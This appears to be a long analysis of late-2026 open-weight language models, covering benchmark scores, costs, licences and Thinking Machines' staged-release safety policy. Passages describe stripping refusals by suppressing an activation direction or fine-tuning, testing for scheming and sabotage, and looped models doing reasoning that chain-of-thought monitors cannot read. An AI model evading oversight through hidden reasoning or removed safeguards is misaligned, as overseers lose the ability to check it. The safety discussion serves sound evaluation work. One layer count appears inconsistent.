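Inkling 2 Small also improved on tests outside the index, which makes it less likely that Thinking Machines simply trained for the index. It scored 438 Elo points higher than the first Inkling on AA-3D, where models build interactive 3D scenes, and 553 points higher on Code2Video-AA, where they make videos by writing code. However, the launch demonstrations included a 3D city and an animated film, so the company had clearly worked on this kind of task too.

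### How much of the difference could be luck?

A different set of tasks of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error estimates how large such differences typically are. For a test with *n* tasks on which a model succeeds with probability *p*, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

FrontierCode has 132 tasks, and Inkling 2 Small scores 25.4% on it. That gives √(0.254 × 0.746 ÷ 132) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which helps if the model's success varies from one attempt to the next. If the three attempts were completely independent, there would in effect be 396 tasks, and the standard error would be 2.2 points. The truth lies somewhere in between, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. (FrontierCode also gives partial credit, so the formula slightly overstates the error.)

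At a weight of 15%, this uncertainty moves the index score by 0.3 to 0.6 points. CritPt has a smaller weight but adds a larger error, up to 0.8 points, because it has only 40 problems. The two Terminal-Bench tests add up to 0.4 points each. AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond are so long that luck hardly affects their scores. The error from AA-Briefcase is harder to estimate because the test produces a rating rather than a percentage, but an error of 50 Elo points would move the index by about 0.4 points.

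Errors on different tests partly cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 1.2 index points for each model, and 1.0 to 1.7 for the difference between two models.

Inkling 2 Small's five-point lead is therefore about three to five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. The real uncertainty about the difference is probably even smaller, because both models faced the same tasks and an unusually hard batch would tend to lower both scores.

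Mistral Large 4 scored 26, while its preview and Meta's Muse Spark Open both scored 25. With a standard error of 1.0 to 1.7, there is perhaps a three-in-four chance that Mistral Large 4 would beat Muse Spark Open on a fresh set of similar tasks. Mistral Large 4 had the highest published score among downloadable models from outside China after 29 October, but a one-point lead is too small to show with much confidence that it was better than Meta's model, or even that three more weeks of training had improved its overall performance on these tests.

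The standard error doesn't cover every source of error. The harness also affects scores, as Mistral Large 4's two Terminal-Bench results show. If we use Mistral's best figures for both coding tests, 19.7% on FrontierCode and 41% on Terminal-Bench, its index score rises from 26 to about 28.4, still well short of Inkling 2 Small's 31.

Changing the weights wouldn't easily reverse the order either. Inkling 2 Small leads in all four categories, though only slightly in some, so changing the category weights alone would not put Mistral Large 4 first. Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have to make up about 36% of the index, instead of 10%, for the two models to draw level.

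### Cheaper but slower

Inkling 2 Small costs 43% less per task than Mistral Large 4 on high effort. It is also cheaper than Mistral Large 4 on medium, which scores eight points lower than Inkling 2 Small:

| | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4, high | Mistral Large 4, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | 31 | 26 | 23 |
| Cost per task | $1.18 | $2.06 | $1.41 |
| Minutes per task | 28 to 31 | 15 to 20 | 11 to 15 |
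| Seconds until the answer begins | 67 to 69 | 64 | 44 |
| Context on the developer's own service | 262,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |

The times are ranges because they depend on how fast the developers' servers are running. Artificial Analysis has listed both 15 and 20 minutes for Mistral Large 4 on its high setting, and its *Thinking Machines* page gives both 28.5 and 30.9 minutes for Inkling 2 Small. Mistral Large 4 finishes sooner by any of these figures. Artificial Analysis lists only one setting for Inkling 2 Small, so there is no comparable measurement of how much its score would drop if it worked faster.

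Mistral's preview cost $4.21 per task. The released model costs half as much and scores slightly higher on the index.

Inkling 2 Small is slow because it writes an average of 150,000 output tokens per task, but these tokens account for little of the cost. At $1.00 per million, they cost $0.15, so the other $1.03 must be for input. An agent sends the record of its work back to the model at every step, so the model reads the same material many times over a long task. Services usually cache this repeated text and charge less for it. Thinking Machines charges $0.03 per million cached tokens, a tenth of its normal input price.

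For long tasks, the cache price can matter more than the prices a host advertises most prominently. *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison on ModelIndex.ai, listed five outside hosts on 13 November. Cloudflare charged the same as Thinking Machines for ordinary input and output but $0.10 per million cached tokens. If cached text makes up half of the $1.03 input bill, an average task would cost about $2.40 there, more than Mistral Large 4 costs on Mistral's service. PrimeIntellect, the cheapest, charged half as much as Thinking Machines for input and output and the same for cached text.

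People who run the models themselves pay for hardware instead of tokens, and Inkling 2 Small needs less of it. Its weights take up a little over half as much memory as Mistral Large 4's at the same precision. A model also stores some data for every token in its context. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 192 kilobytes per token for Inkling 2 Small and 81 for Mistral Large 4, which seems to favour Mistral.

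On long jobs, though, Inkling 2 Small probably needs less memory than Mistral Large 4. Forty of Inkling 2 Small's 48 layers use only recent text, so software can discard what they stored about older tokens. If every layer stores the same amount per token, an older token needs only about 32 kilobytes. A million tokens would then take up roughly 33 gigabytes, compared with 83 for Mistral Large 4.

### Which model suits which work

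Inkling 2 Small is the better first choice for changing an existing codebase. It leads clearly on FrontierCode, the test closest to that work, and costs less. Mistral Large 4 is better for jobs an agent does through a command line, such as setting up a server or repairing a broken installation. It scores about twice as high as Inkling 2 Small on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and even higher in a coding harness that suits it. It also has the stronger record in defensive cybersecurity.

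Inkling 2 Small is probably also better for reports, spreadsheets and presentations, and for research-level physics. Based on the preview, Mistral Large 4 looks stronger at moving data between business applications.

The better model for factual questions depends on how much a wrong answer matters. A law firm that wants a model to say when it doesn't know should prefer Inkling 2 Small. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong guesses, that model's tendency to decline to answer is a disadvantage, and Mistral Large 4 might do just as well.

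Mistral Large 4 is faster, especially on medium, which makes it the better choice if a person is waiting for the result. A company that leaves agents running overnight won't care whether a task takes 15 minutes or 30, and can save money with Inkling 2 Small. Both models take about a minute to begin an answer at these settings, so neither is pleasant for quick conversation.

Mistral's multilingual training is a good reason to try its model first for work in European languages other than English, but a company would do better to test both models on a few dozen of its own documents.

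## 5 to 12 November: from a promised release to published weights

During its first week, Inkling 2 Small led the open-weight models from outside China only if a promise to publish the weights was enough to count it as open-weight. Thinking Machines withheld the weights at launch because outside testers had not finished their safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker from the first day, but they couldn't download their modified versions until the company published the weights.

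### The policy behind the delay

Thinking Machines was following a policy it had set out on 31 July, the day after it released Inkling Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can undo a release. A developer that later discovers a dangerous flaw can fix it only in its own copy, which is also true of Mistral Large 4.

The company also cannot rely on the model to keep refusing harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, points out that people can get round built-in safeguards by fine-tuning a model or by wording requests so that it fails to refuse. Thinking Machines cites 2024 research by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusals depend on a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Someone with the weights can suppress that direction and leave most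 of the model's abilities intact.

The company therefore asks two questions before a release. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it for them, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The second is whether the "ecosystem", meaning everyone who would have to cope with the misuse, is ready. For example, a model that is good at finding security flaws in hospital software does less damage if the hospitals have already patched them. A release that is too risky today could become acceptable later, even if the model stays the same.

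Thinking Machines describes several stages between a closed model and open weights. A developer can first give selected defenders hosted access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and then let the public use the model while watching for abuse. The next stage is hosted fine-tuning on a platform like Tinker. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access, but the company can still monitor customers and cut them off.

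The company says that at each stage it will choose the most open option the evidence supports, and that the stages do not automatically end in a release. But it left the hardest questions for later, including what evidence justifies moving to the next stage and what should stop the process. It promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Nobody could tell from the July policy alone which test result would have kept Inkling 2 Small closed.

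The launch announcement also seems slightly at odds with the policy. Before the testing was complete, Thinking Machines said it intended to publish the weights "next week", so it evidently expected the model to pass. It may have had good reason to, since testers can report early findings. But it's harder to act on a bad result once customers and journalists expect a release within days.

### What the testers looked for in the first Inklings

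The July models are the best guide to what Thinking Machines means by external safety testing. Four organisations had early access to Inkling:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
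| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model recognises that it is being tested |

Thinking Machines also ran its own tests. One set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* adds that the company tested for flattery, manipulation and agreement with users' delusions, partly through long conversations, because some of these problems don't appear in a single answer.

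The company also fine-tuned the models to bring out their most harmful capabilities. This is probably the most informative kind of test for an open-weight release. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an ordinary test shows only that the refusal works. An attacker with the weights will remove the refusal first, so testers need to remove it too before measuring what the model can do.

In Thinking Machines' own tests, both Inklings performed about as well as other open-weight models. Based on all the evidence, the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

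That is a test of marginal risk, and a fairly easy one to pass for a model that isn't the best available. It favors Inkling 2 Small because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which anyone could already download, score a point higher on the Intelligence Index. But the index doesn't measure danger, and a model with a lower overall score could still be better at some harmful task.

The standard also gets looser with every release. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, the total risk can keep rising without any single release failing the test. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticises developers' release decisions as a moving target, tied to internal frameworks and without outside oversight. It also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba have published models without safety evaluations comparable to those of a similarly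 capable rival. A careful company that delays its own model may therefore have little effect on what attackers can download.

The July findings don't carry over to Inkling 2 Small, which needed a new assessment, including new fine-tuning tests. Its scores on FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA are several times those of Inkling Small, and the ability to write difficult code and work through long jobs with tools also helps attackers.

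Even work described as "external testing" can be quite limited. When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, to review its fine-tuning tests. METR (2025) examined the method for two of the three risk categories that OpenAI tracks. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. Such a review is useful, but readers need to know its limits before relying on it.

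Willison found the model card for Thinking Machines' first Inkling much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

### Whether a week is long enough

The public wait for Inkling 2 Small was shorter than for Inkling Small or Mistral Large 4, whose developers had also promised the weights in advance:

| Model | Announced | Weights public | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 15 July | None |
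| Inkling Small | 15 July | 30 July | 15 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 29 October | 23 days |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | About 12 November | About 7 days |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 20 November | None |

These waits run from announcement to release and don't show how long testing took. Outside testers tested the first Inkling before its launch, and those for Inkling 2 Small may have started well before 5 November. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini without a wait. That decision is easy to defend because Mini is a weaker model and the larger model's weights were already public.

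The day after the launch, Frank (2026) published *Inkling 2 Small: An Inkling of Profanity*, an analysis for the evaluation company Vals AI of the hosted model's reasoning in 2,655 runs on 13 benchmarks. The model used the same strong swear word in 50 of them, usually late in a long run that went on to fail. Two runs accounted for 241 of the 316 uses.

Swearing is harmless, but the study shows both what a quick check can find and what it can miss. A behaviour that appears in 2% of runs is easy to spot in a sample of that size. Suppose instead that a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 runs. The chance of 2,655 runs missing it completely is:

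(1 − 1/10,000)^2,655 ≈ 77%

With seven times as many runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 16%. The chance of missing a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 runs is still 83%. If people use the model for a million tasks a day, the rarer behaviour will appear about ten times a day.

Red-teamers do better than this because they look for trouble instead of waiting for it to appear. But attackers will look for it too, and after a release they have as long as they like. Estimating how far they could get is an unsolved problem. Ten weeks before the launch, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits to work on such questions, including how quickly a model's safeguards weaken as an attacker puts in more time, data or effort, and whether any safeguard can survive fine-tuning.

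A week of public access does even less to answer the company's second question, about the ecosystem, because many organisations take longer than a week to install a security update. Monitoring Tinker customers will catch some careless misuse, but a competent attacker who knows the weights are coming next week has good reason to wait for them.

A week is long enough to run a prepared set of tests and fix obvious faults, but too short to rule out a serious problem. The better argument for the release is that attackers already had Chinese models of about the same general ability.

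### The release, and how long Mistral led

Thinking Machines published the weights on about 12 November. The exact day is slightly uncertain, but on 9 November Maier still described Mistral Large 4 as the strongest open-weight model from outside China, and by 13 November a price comparison on ModelIndex.ai listed five other companies hosting Inkling 2 Small.

Mistral Large 4 had therefore led for one week when a higher score appeared, and for two weeks when people could download the model that had earned it. The order of events depends on whether promised weights count:

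| Period | Leader outside China, counting promised weights | Leader outside China, counting only published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 15 October | Probably the Mistral Large 4 preview | Probably one of the first Inklings |
| 15 to 29 October | Muse Spark Open, level with the preview from 27 October | Muse Spark Open |
| 29 October to 5 November | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral Large 4 |
| 5 to about 12 November | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 |
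| From about 12 November | Inkling 2 Small | Inkling 2 Small |

The score of 31 dates from 5 November, so it is for the version on Tinker. It is unclear whether Artificial Analysis has since tested the published weights. Their score would probably be similar, because Thinking Machines trained the model in the same number formats it used for the published weights. A late round of safety training could have changed the model a little, but Lambert estimated that such training lowered Muse Spark Open's score by only about one index point. Inkling 2 Small would still have a comfortable lead after a drop of that size.

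A repeat would still be worthwhile because, with the weights on its own machines, Artificial Analysis could run its private tests without sending the questions to Thinking Machines.

### What the two licences allow

Many users will notice no difference between the licences. A hospital could download either model, fine-tune it on its own records and run it on its own servers without paying the developer. The difference appears when a company wants to sell access to the model itself:

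| Use | Inkling 2 Small (Apache 2.0) | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Run it inside a company | Yes | Yes |
| Modify it and use the result commercially | Yes | Yes |
| Sell hosted access to it | Yes | Only with a commercial licence from Mistral |

Apache 2.0 has few conditions. People who pass the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. They also get permission to use any patents the contributors hold on the work, but lose that permission if they sue someone for infringing a patent by using the work.

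Mistral's restriction protects its main business. If anyone could host Mistral Large 4, a cloud company that had paid nothing towards the training could undercut Mistral's own service. By 13 November, PrimeIntellect was already undercutting Thinking Machines this way, offering Inkling 2 Small at half the price per token. Thinking Machines has less to lose because it wants customers to pay for fine-tuning on Tinker, although other companies can offer fine-tuning too.

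The restriction also affects people who never plan to host a model. Few small companies can afford a server that holds a trillion parameters, so they have to rent access. Customers using Inkling 2 Small can switch hosts if one raises its prices or closes, but every host of Mistral Large 4 needs Mistral's agreement. Pierre Stock's argument that nobody can cut off access to public weights is therefore much stronger for a bank with its own data centre than for a ten-person start-up.

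The Inkling licence may be less free in practice than its name suggests. In *Apache-2.0 license clarification*, a discussion on Hugging Face, where Thinking Machines publishes its weights, a user objected that the first Inkling also came with an acceptable use policy. The user said this policy covers the weights as well as the hosted service. Apache 2.0 does not restrict what people may use a work for, so such a policy, if binding, would make the overall terms stricter. A company planning to build on Inkling 2 Small should check whether the download includes a similar policy.

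### Whether rankings should count promised weights

Artificial Analysis did not count Inkling 2 Small as an open-weight model at launch. Nine days earlier, it had counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as one, although Moonshot AI had not yet published the weights.

Counting a model as open-weight before its weights were published mattered much more for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for Inkling 2 Small. Counting Inkling early would have dated a change of leader a week too soon, while counting Kimi early reduced the reported gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model from 26 points to 12. Someone who saw only the 12-point figure on 27 October would have badly overestimated the models they could download that day.

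There is a reasonable case for counting promised releases, because a company about to spend a large sum on servers wants to know which models are coming. Developers also have a good record of keeping these promises. Mistral released Large 4 within the month it had promised, Thinking Machines released both Inkling Small and Inkling 2 Small after holding them back, and Moonshot later released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

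But until the developer releases the weights, its customers have none of the advantages of an open model. The developer can still change the model, raise the price or withdraw access, and outside researchers can't inspect the weights. Thinking Machines also says that its staged process may end without a release, so anyone who already ranks the model as open is assuming that the safety tests will go well. Ranking it as open early also gives the developer the publicity of an open release, which makes cancelling the release more embarrassing if the tests go badly.

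The simplest solution would be to show such models in the ranking with their scores, label them "pending release", and leave them out of any statement about the best open-weight model. Artificial Analysis could then include them in such statements on the day the weights appear, ideally after testing the published files.

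## Where the leader stands against Chinese and closed models

Inkling 2 Small was 15 points behind the best Chinese open-weight model when Thinking Machines launched it on 5 November. Two days earlier, it would have been only one point behind. The gap grew because Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Moonshot had promised them by that date, as 杨 reported. Raschka (2026) gives the release date in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) appeared early the next morning.

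| Model | Status on 5 November | Intelligence Index v5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed, US | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed, US | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed, US | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed, US | 50 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight, China | 46 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed, US | 36 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Open-weight, China | 32 | – |
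| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight, China | 32 | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | Pending release, US | 31 | $1.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | Closed, US | 31 | $7.77 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight, France | 26 | $2.06 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open-weight, US | 25 | – |

(Some of these scores come from version 5.0 and others from 5.0.1.)

Claude Opus 5.5 led when version 5 came out, but Artificial Analysis announced a day later that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it. Inkling 2 Small was therefore at least 27 points behind the best closed model. Moonshot's release cut the gap between Opus and the best open-weight model from any country from 26 points to 12.

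The release also strengthens the safety case for publishing Inkling 2 Small, because attackers could already download a much more capable model by the time Thinking Machines published the weights.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro does better

Most of the 15 points come from work at a command line:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Inkling 2 Small | Difference in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67% | 13% | 5.4 |
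| Terminal-Bench-Science | 34% | 5.7% | 4.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73% | 46% | 1.4 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1672 Elo | 1527 Elo | 1.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 37% | 29% | 0.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.5% | 25.4% | 0.0 |
| The other three tests together | – | – | about 2 |

The two Terminal-Bench tests account for nearly two-thirds of the gap. Kimi's 34% on the newer science test suggests that its command-line skill does not come only from familiarity with a public test. The two models are level on FrontierCode.

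Kimi is also far larger than Inkling 2 Small. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly five times as many. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, too much for eight of Nvidia's B300 chips to hold. Moonshot releases the model under its own licence. A company that mainly wants to maintain its own code on its own machines gives up little by choosing Inkling 2 Small.

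### Closed models at the same price

Price is a poor reason to choose Inkling 2 Small over a closed model. GPT-6.1 Sol costs nine cents more per task and scores 24 points higher. Artificial Analysis described Inkling 2 Small as cheaper than several models with similar scores, and the two it named, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on medium effort, do cost more. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 28 for $0.15 per task, about an eighth of Inkling 2 Small's price.

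Even on a host that charged half of Thinking Machines' prices, Inkling 2 Small would cost about four times as much per task as Luna. The good reasons for using it are those of any open-weight model, mainly control over data and access.

### December: Amazon takes the lead

Inkling 2 Small led open-weight models outside China for just under three weeks. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) published the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and long office tasks. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives Ergo's size as 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, so other companies may need some time to run it well.

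Two days later, Raschka ranked Ergo first among American open-weight models. That ranking uses the Progress Index, the scale Artificial Analysis built for comparing models from different periods, so its numbers can't be set beside Inkling 2 Small's 31:

| Model | Progress Index, 3 December | Days since a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – |
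| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 |

For the last column, Raschka finds the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score at the start of September, and Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's in early June. Kimi was therefore 64 days behind on its release date, and Ergo was 175 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

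Measured this way, Ergo is 84 days behind Kimi, and Kimi is 93 days behind the frontier. In points, though, Ergo trails Kimi by only 14, while Kimi trails Fable 5.2 by 31. The closed frontier rose faster in the autumn than in the summer, so a month's lag now means a larger gap in points than it did in July. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

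Would Ergo also lead on the Intelligence Index? Amazon's launch table covers four of its nine tests, which together carry 45% of the weight:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, Elo | 1615 | 1672 | 1498 | 1527 | 1347 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0% | 73.3% | 62.2% | 45.6% | 57.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2% | 63.3% | 36.9% | 12.9% | 30.1% |
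| Terminal-Bench-Science | 21.3% | 35.7% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Index points from these four | 19.7 | 24.1 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

Ergo is eight points ahead of Inkling 2 Small here. Inkling 2 Small gets about 19 of its 31 points from the other five tests, and Ergo would need a little over 11 from them, about 40% less, to match its total. If Ergo did equally well on those tests, it would score 38 or 39, clearly above GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

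The first two rows come from public leaderboards, but Amazon ran nearly all of the Terminal-Bench tests itself. Amazon doesn't seem to have been unfair to its rivals on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its 12.9% for Inkling 2 Small is close to Artificial Analysis's 13%, and its 30.1% for Mistral Large 4 is higher than the 25% in the Intelligence Index. On the science test, Amazon's figure for Inkling 2 Small is about half of Artificial Analysis's, a difference of less than half an index point.

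In Amazon's full table, Ergo beats both Inkling 2 Small and Mistral Large 4 on eleven of the twelve tests. The exception is GDPval-AA, where all the strong models score within a few points of each other. So Ergo is very probably the new leader outside China, not only in the United States.

Ergo beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests, which consist of tasks from the company's own businesses, but Kimi wins eight of the nine public ones. Amazon says it kept the private tasks out of training and considers them its most objective measure. But it chose both the training data and the tasks, and a model built for Amazon's kind of work should do well on them. The table also leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so Amazon's statement that Ergo comes first or second among open-weight models on coding applies only to the models Amazon picked.

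The change of leader looks much smaller on a separate ranking, the Agent Arena Index. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo leads Inkling 2 Small by four points on that index, and that Inkling 2 Small remains stronger in general chat. If the index works like an Elo rating, a four-point lead means winning about 50.6% of comparisons, which is practically a tie.

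Inkling 2 Small, the November leader, only ties with Mistral Large 4 in Amazon's table, where each wins six tests. Inkling 2 Small is better at most of the software engineering tests and at producing documents, while Mistral Large 4 is better at command-line work, automation and machine-learning research. Amazon had no stake in which of the two came out ahead. Its selection leans heavily towards agent tasks and has no exam questions or tests of factual recall, which produced a good part of Inkling 2 Small's five-point lead.

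### Inkling 2 Mini and the small models

Among models that fit on a laptop, developers outside China are no longer behind. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Mini, which came out on 20 November, a score of 20 on version 5 of the index. Two Chinese models of similar total size, Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B, have the same score:

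| | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | 20 | 20 |
| Active parameters, counting repeats | 5.4 billion | 27 billion |
| Output tokens per task | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.59 | $3.53 |
| Minutes per task | 9.0 | 38.2 |

Inkling 2 Mini generates more text but uses only about a third of the computation. In July, Thinking Machines' earlier model Inkling Small needed 276 billion parameters to reach what is now a score of 13. Inkling 2 Mini scores seven points higher with less than a tenth of the parameters.

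Inkling 2 Small is a looped transformer in which 12 of the 24 layers run three times. The repeats add computation without adding weights to store, so the model takes up only about 20 gigabytes. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by running it offline on a MacBook on a plane, where it wrote a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

Thinking Machines found that the extra passes from looping improved results on long documents but not on tests of factual knowledge, where Inkling 2 Mini does about as well as other models of its size. The company recommends giving the model a search tool.

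Looping may also make models less safe. Developers and outside researchers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A looped model can do more of its reasoning between tokens, where nobody can read it. Thinking Machines measured this on a research version with an adjustable number of loops. The longest task the model could manage without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. With more loops, its chain of thought got shorter but stayed legible, and it showed no increase in its tendency towards sabotage. Thirty-seven seconds is still short, but a larger model with the same design might do much more reasoning that nobody can read.

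One good model doesn't establish a lead across its size class. On 2 December, Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) gave a score of 11 to a Chinese model with 15 billion parameters. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is twice as large, scores 6. Users who don't need to work offline can also choose GPT-6 Luna, which scores 28 and costs a quarter as much as Inkling 2 Mini does on Tinker.

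### Why the country of origin matters

A ranking that leaves out China is useful because in July 2026 it became doubtful that everyone could count on using Chinese models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. IT-Online reprinted a post by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that mentioned reports of US officials considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had also weighed sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, or training a model on another model's output.

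The index gives a rough measure of how much capability American companies would have lost under a ban on Chinese models. On 5 November, the best open-weight model still available to them would have scored 26 instead of 46. A week later, it would have scored 31, and in December, with Ergo, probably in the high thirties. Each new leader outside China reduces the loss to American companies, and so perhaps makes a ban easier for officials to propose.

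Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies responded with an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising, since Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as being on the opposing side that same week. Willison was more surprised by the letter's defense of distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique. American developers have their own reasons to defend it, since Thinking Machines trained the first Inkling partly on data from a Kimi model.

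Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it, Amodei said the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that he instead supports controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

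The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The signatories expect broad access to favour defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, and Anthropic published the argument with biology as its main example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against that virus would take years even if everything went well. He wants to settle the question case by case, with tests before release.

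That is reasonable, but a mandatory test would affect American and Chinese developers differently. The US government can stop an American company from publishing a model that fails, but it can't stop Moonshot from publishing one in China. It could only restrict American companies from using or hosting that model. If a Chinese model failed, or its developer refused to take part, a testing rule could become the ban that Amodei says he doesn't want.

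Companies on both sides of the dispute have a commercial interest in it. Closed-model companies such as Anthropic stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open models, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Nvidia, one of the signatories, sells the chips that people need to run open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that China's lead makes open weights seem foreign and almost unpatriotic to some Americans. Strong American models such as Inkling 2 Small and Ergo should weaken that association.

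Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that Mistral Large 4 should be the default choice for companies, and called it a turning point that lets Europe build on its own models instead of only making applications for other people's. He warned that Chinese models might become subject to export controls, and that a developer could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets.

Stock's first reason conflicts with his best argument for open weights, that nobody can cut off access once they are public. An export control could keep a company from getting the next Chinese model, but the copy already on its server would keep working. A ban on use is a bigger threat, because a bank will obey the law even if it has the weights.

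The second reason is stronger. A weights file can't send anything anywhere by itself, but an agent with access to email and the internet can, and nobody knows how to search a trillion parameters for a hidden instruction. The same risk applies to French and American models, so a careful company should limit what any agent can access.

The opposing view is that a model's origin matters much less when its weights can be downloaded than when it is a hosted service. A company that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines sends no data to China and doesn't depend on Z.ai's goodwill. Hugging Face's staff evidently agreed when they turned to a Z.ai model after the July break-in, and it was the American government that cut customers off from two models in June. For someone in Paris or São Paulo, a Chinese model on a local server may well be more dependable than a hosted American one.

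That argument works well for a company choosing a single model today, but less well for one that expects to upgrade every few months, because it depends on its supplier continuing to publish models. A model's country of origin also matters to anyone who sells to governments or banks, whose rules may exclude Chinese software wherever it runs.

### How strong the field outside China is

At least five companies outside China published a model with more than 500 billion parameters in the second half of 2026: Thinking Machines, Meta, Reflection AI, Mistral and Amazon. Nvidia, Google and OpenAI have also published open-weight models. All eight companies except Mistral are American.

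The lead changes hands quickly. This list counts only models that people could download at the time, and the first two entries are probable rather than certain:

| Leader outside China | Developer | From | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | June | About six weeks |
| Inkling, then Inkling Small | Thinking Machines | 15 July | Three months |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 15 October | Two weeks |
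| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 29 October | Two weeks |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | About 12 November | Just under three weeks |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December | – |

Four of the five changes came within seven weeks. Such fast turnover usually means that several competitors are close together, as they were in November, when the top three models outside China scored 31, 26 and 25 and came from three different companies. In June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Nemotron 3 Ultra on an older and easier version of the index, the top three American models scored 47.7, 39.2 and 36.0, and Nvidia had made two of them. Ergo has probably widened the gap between first and third again, to about 12 points.

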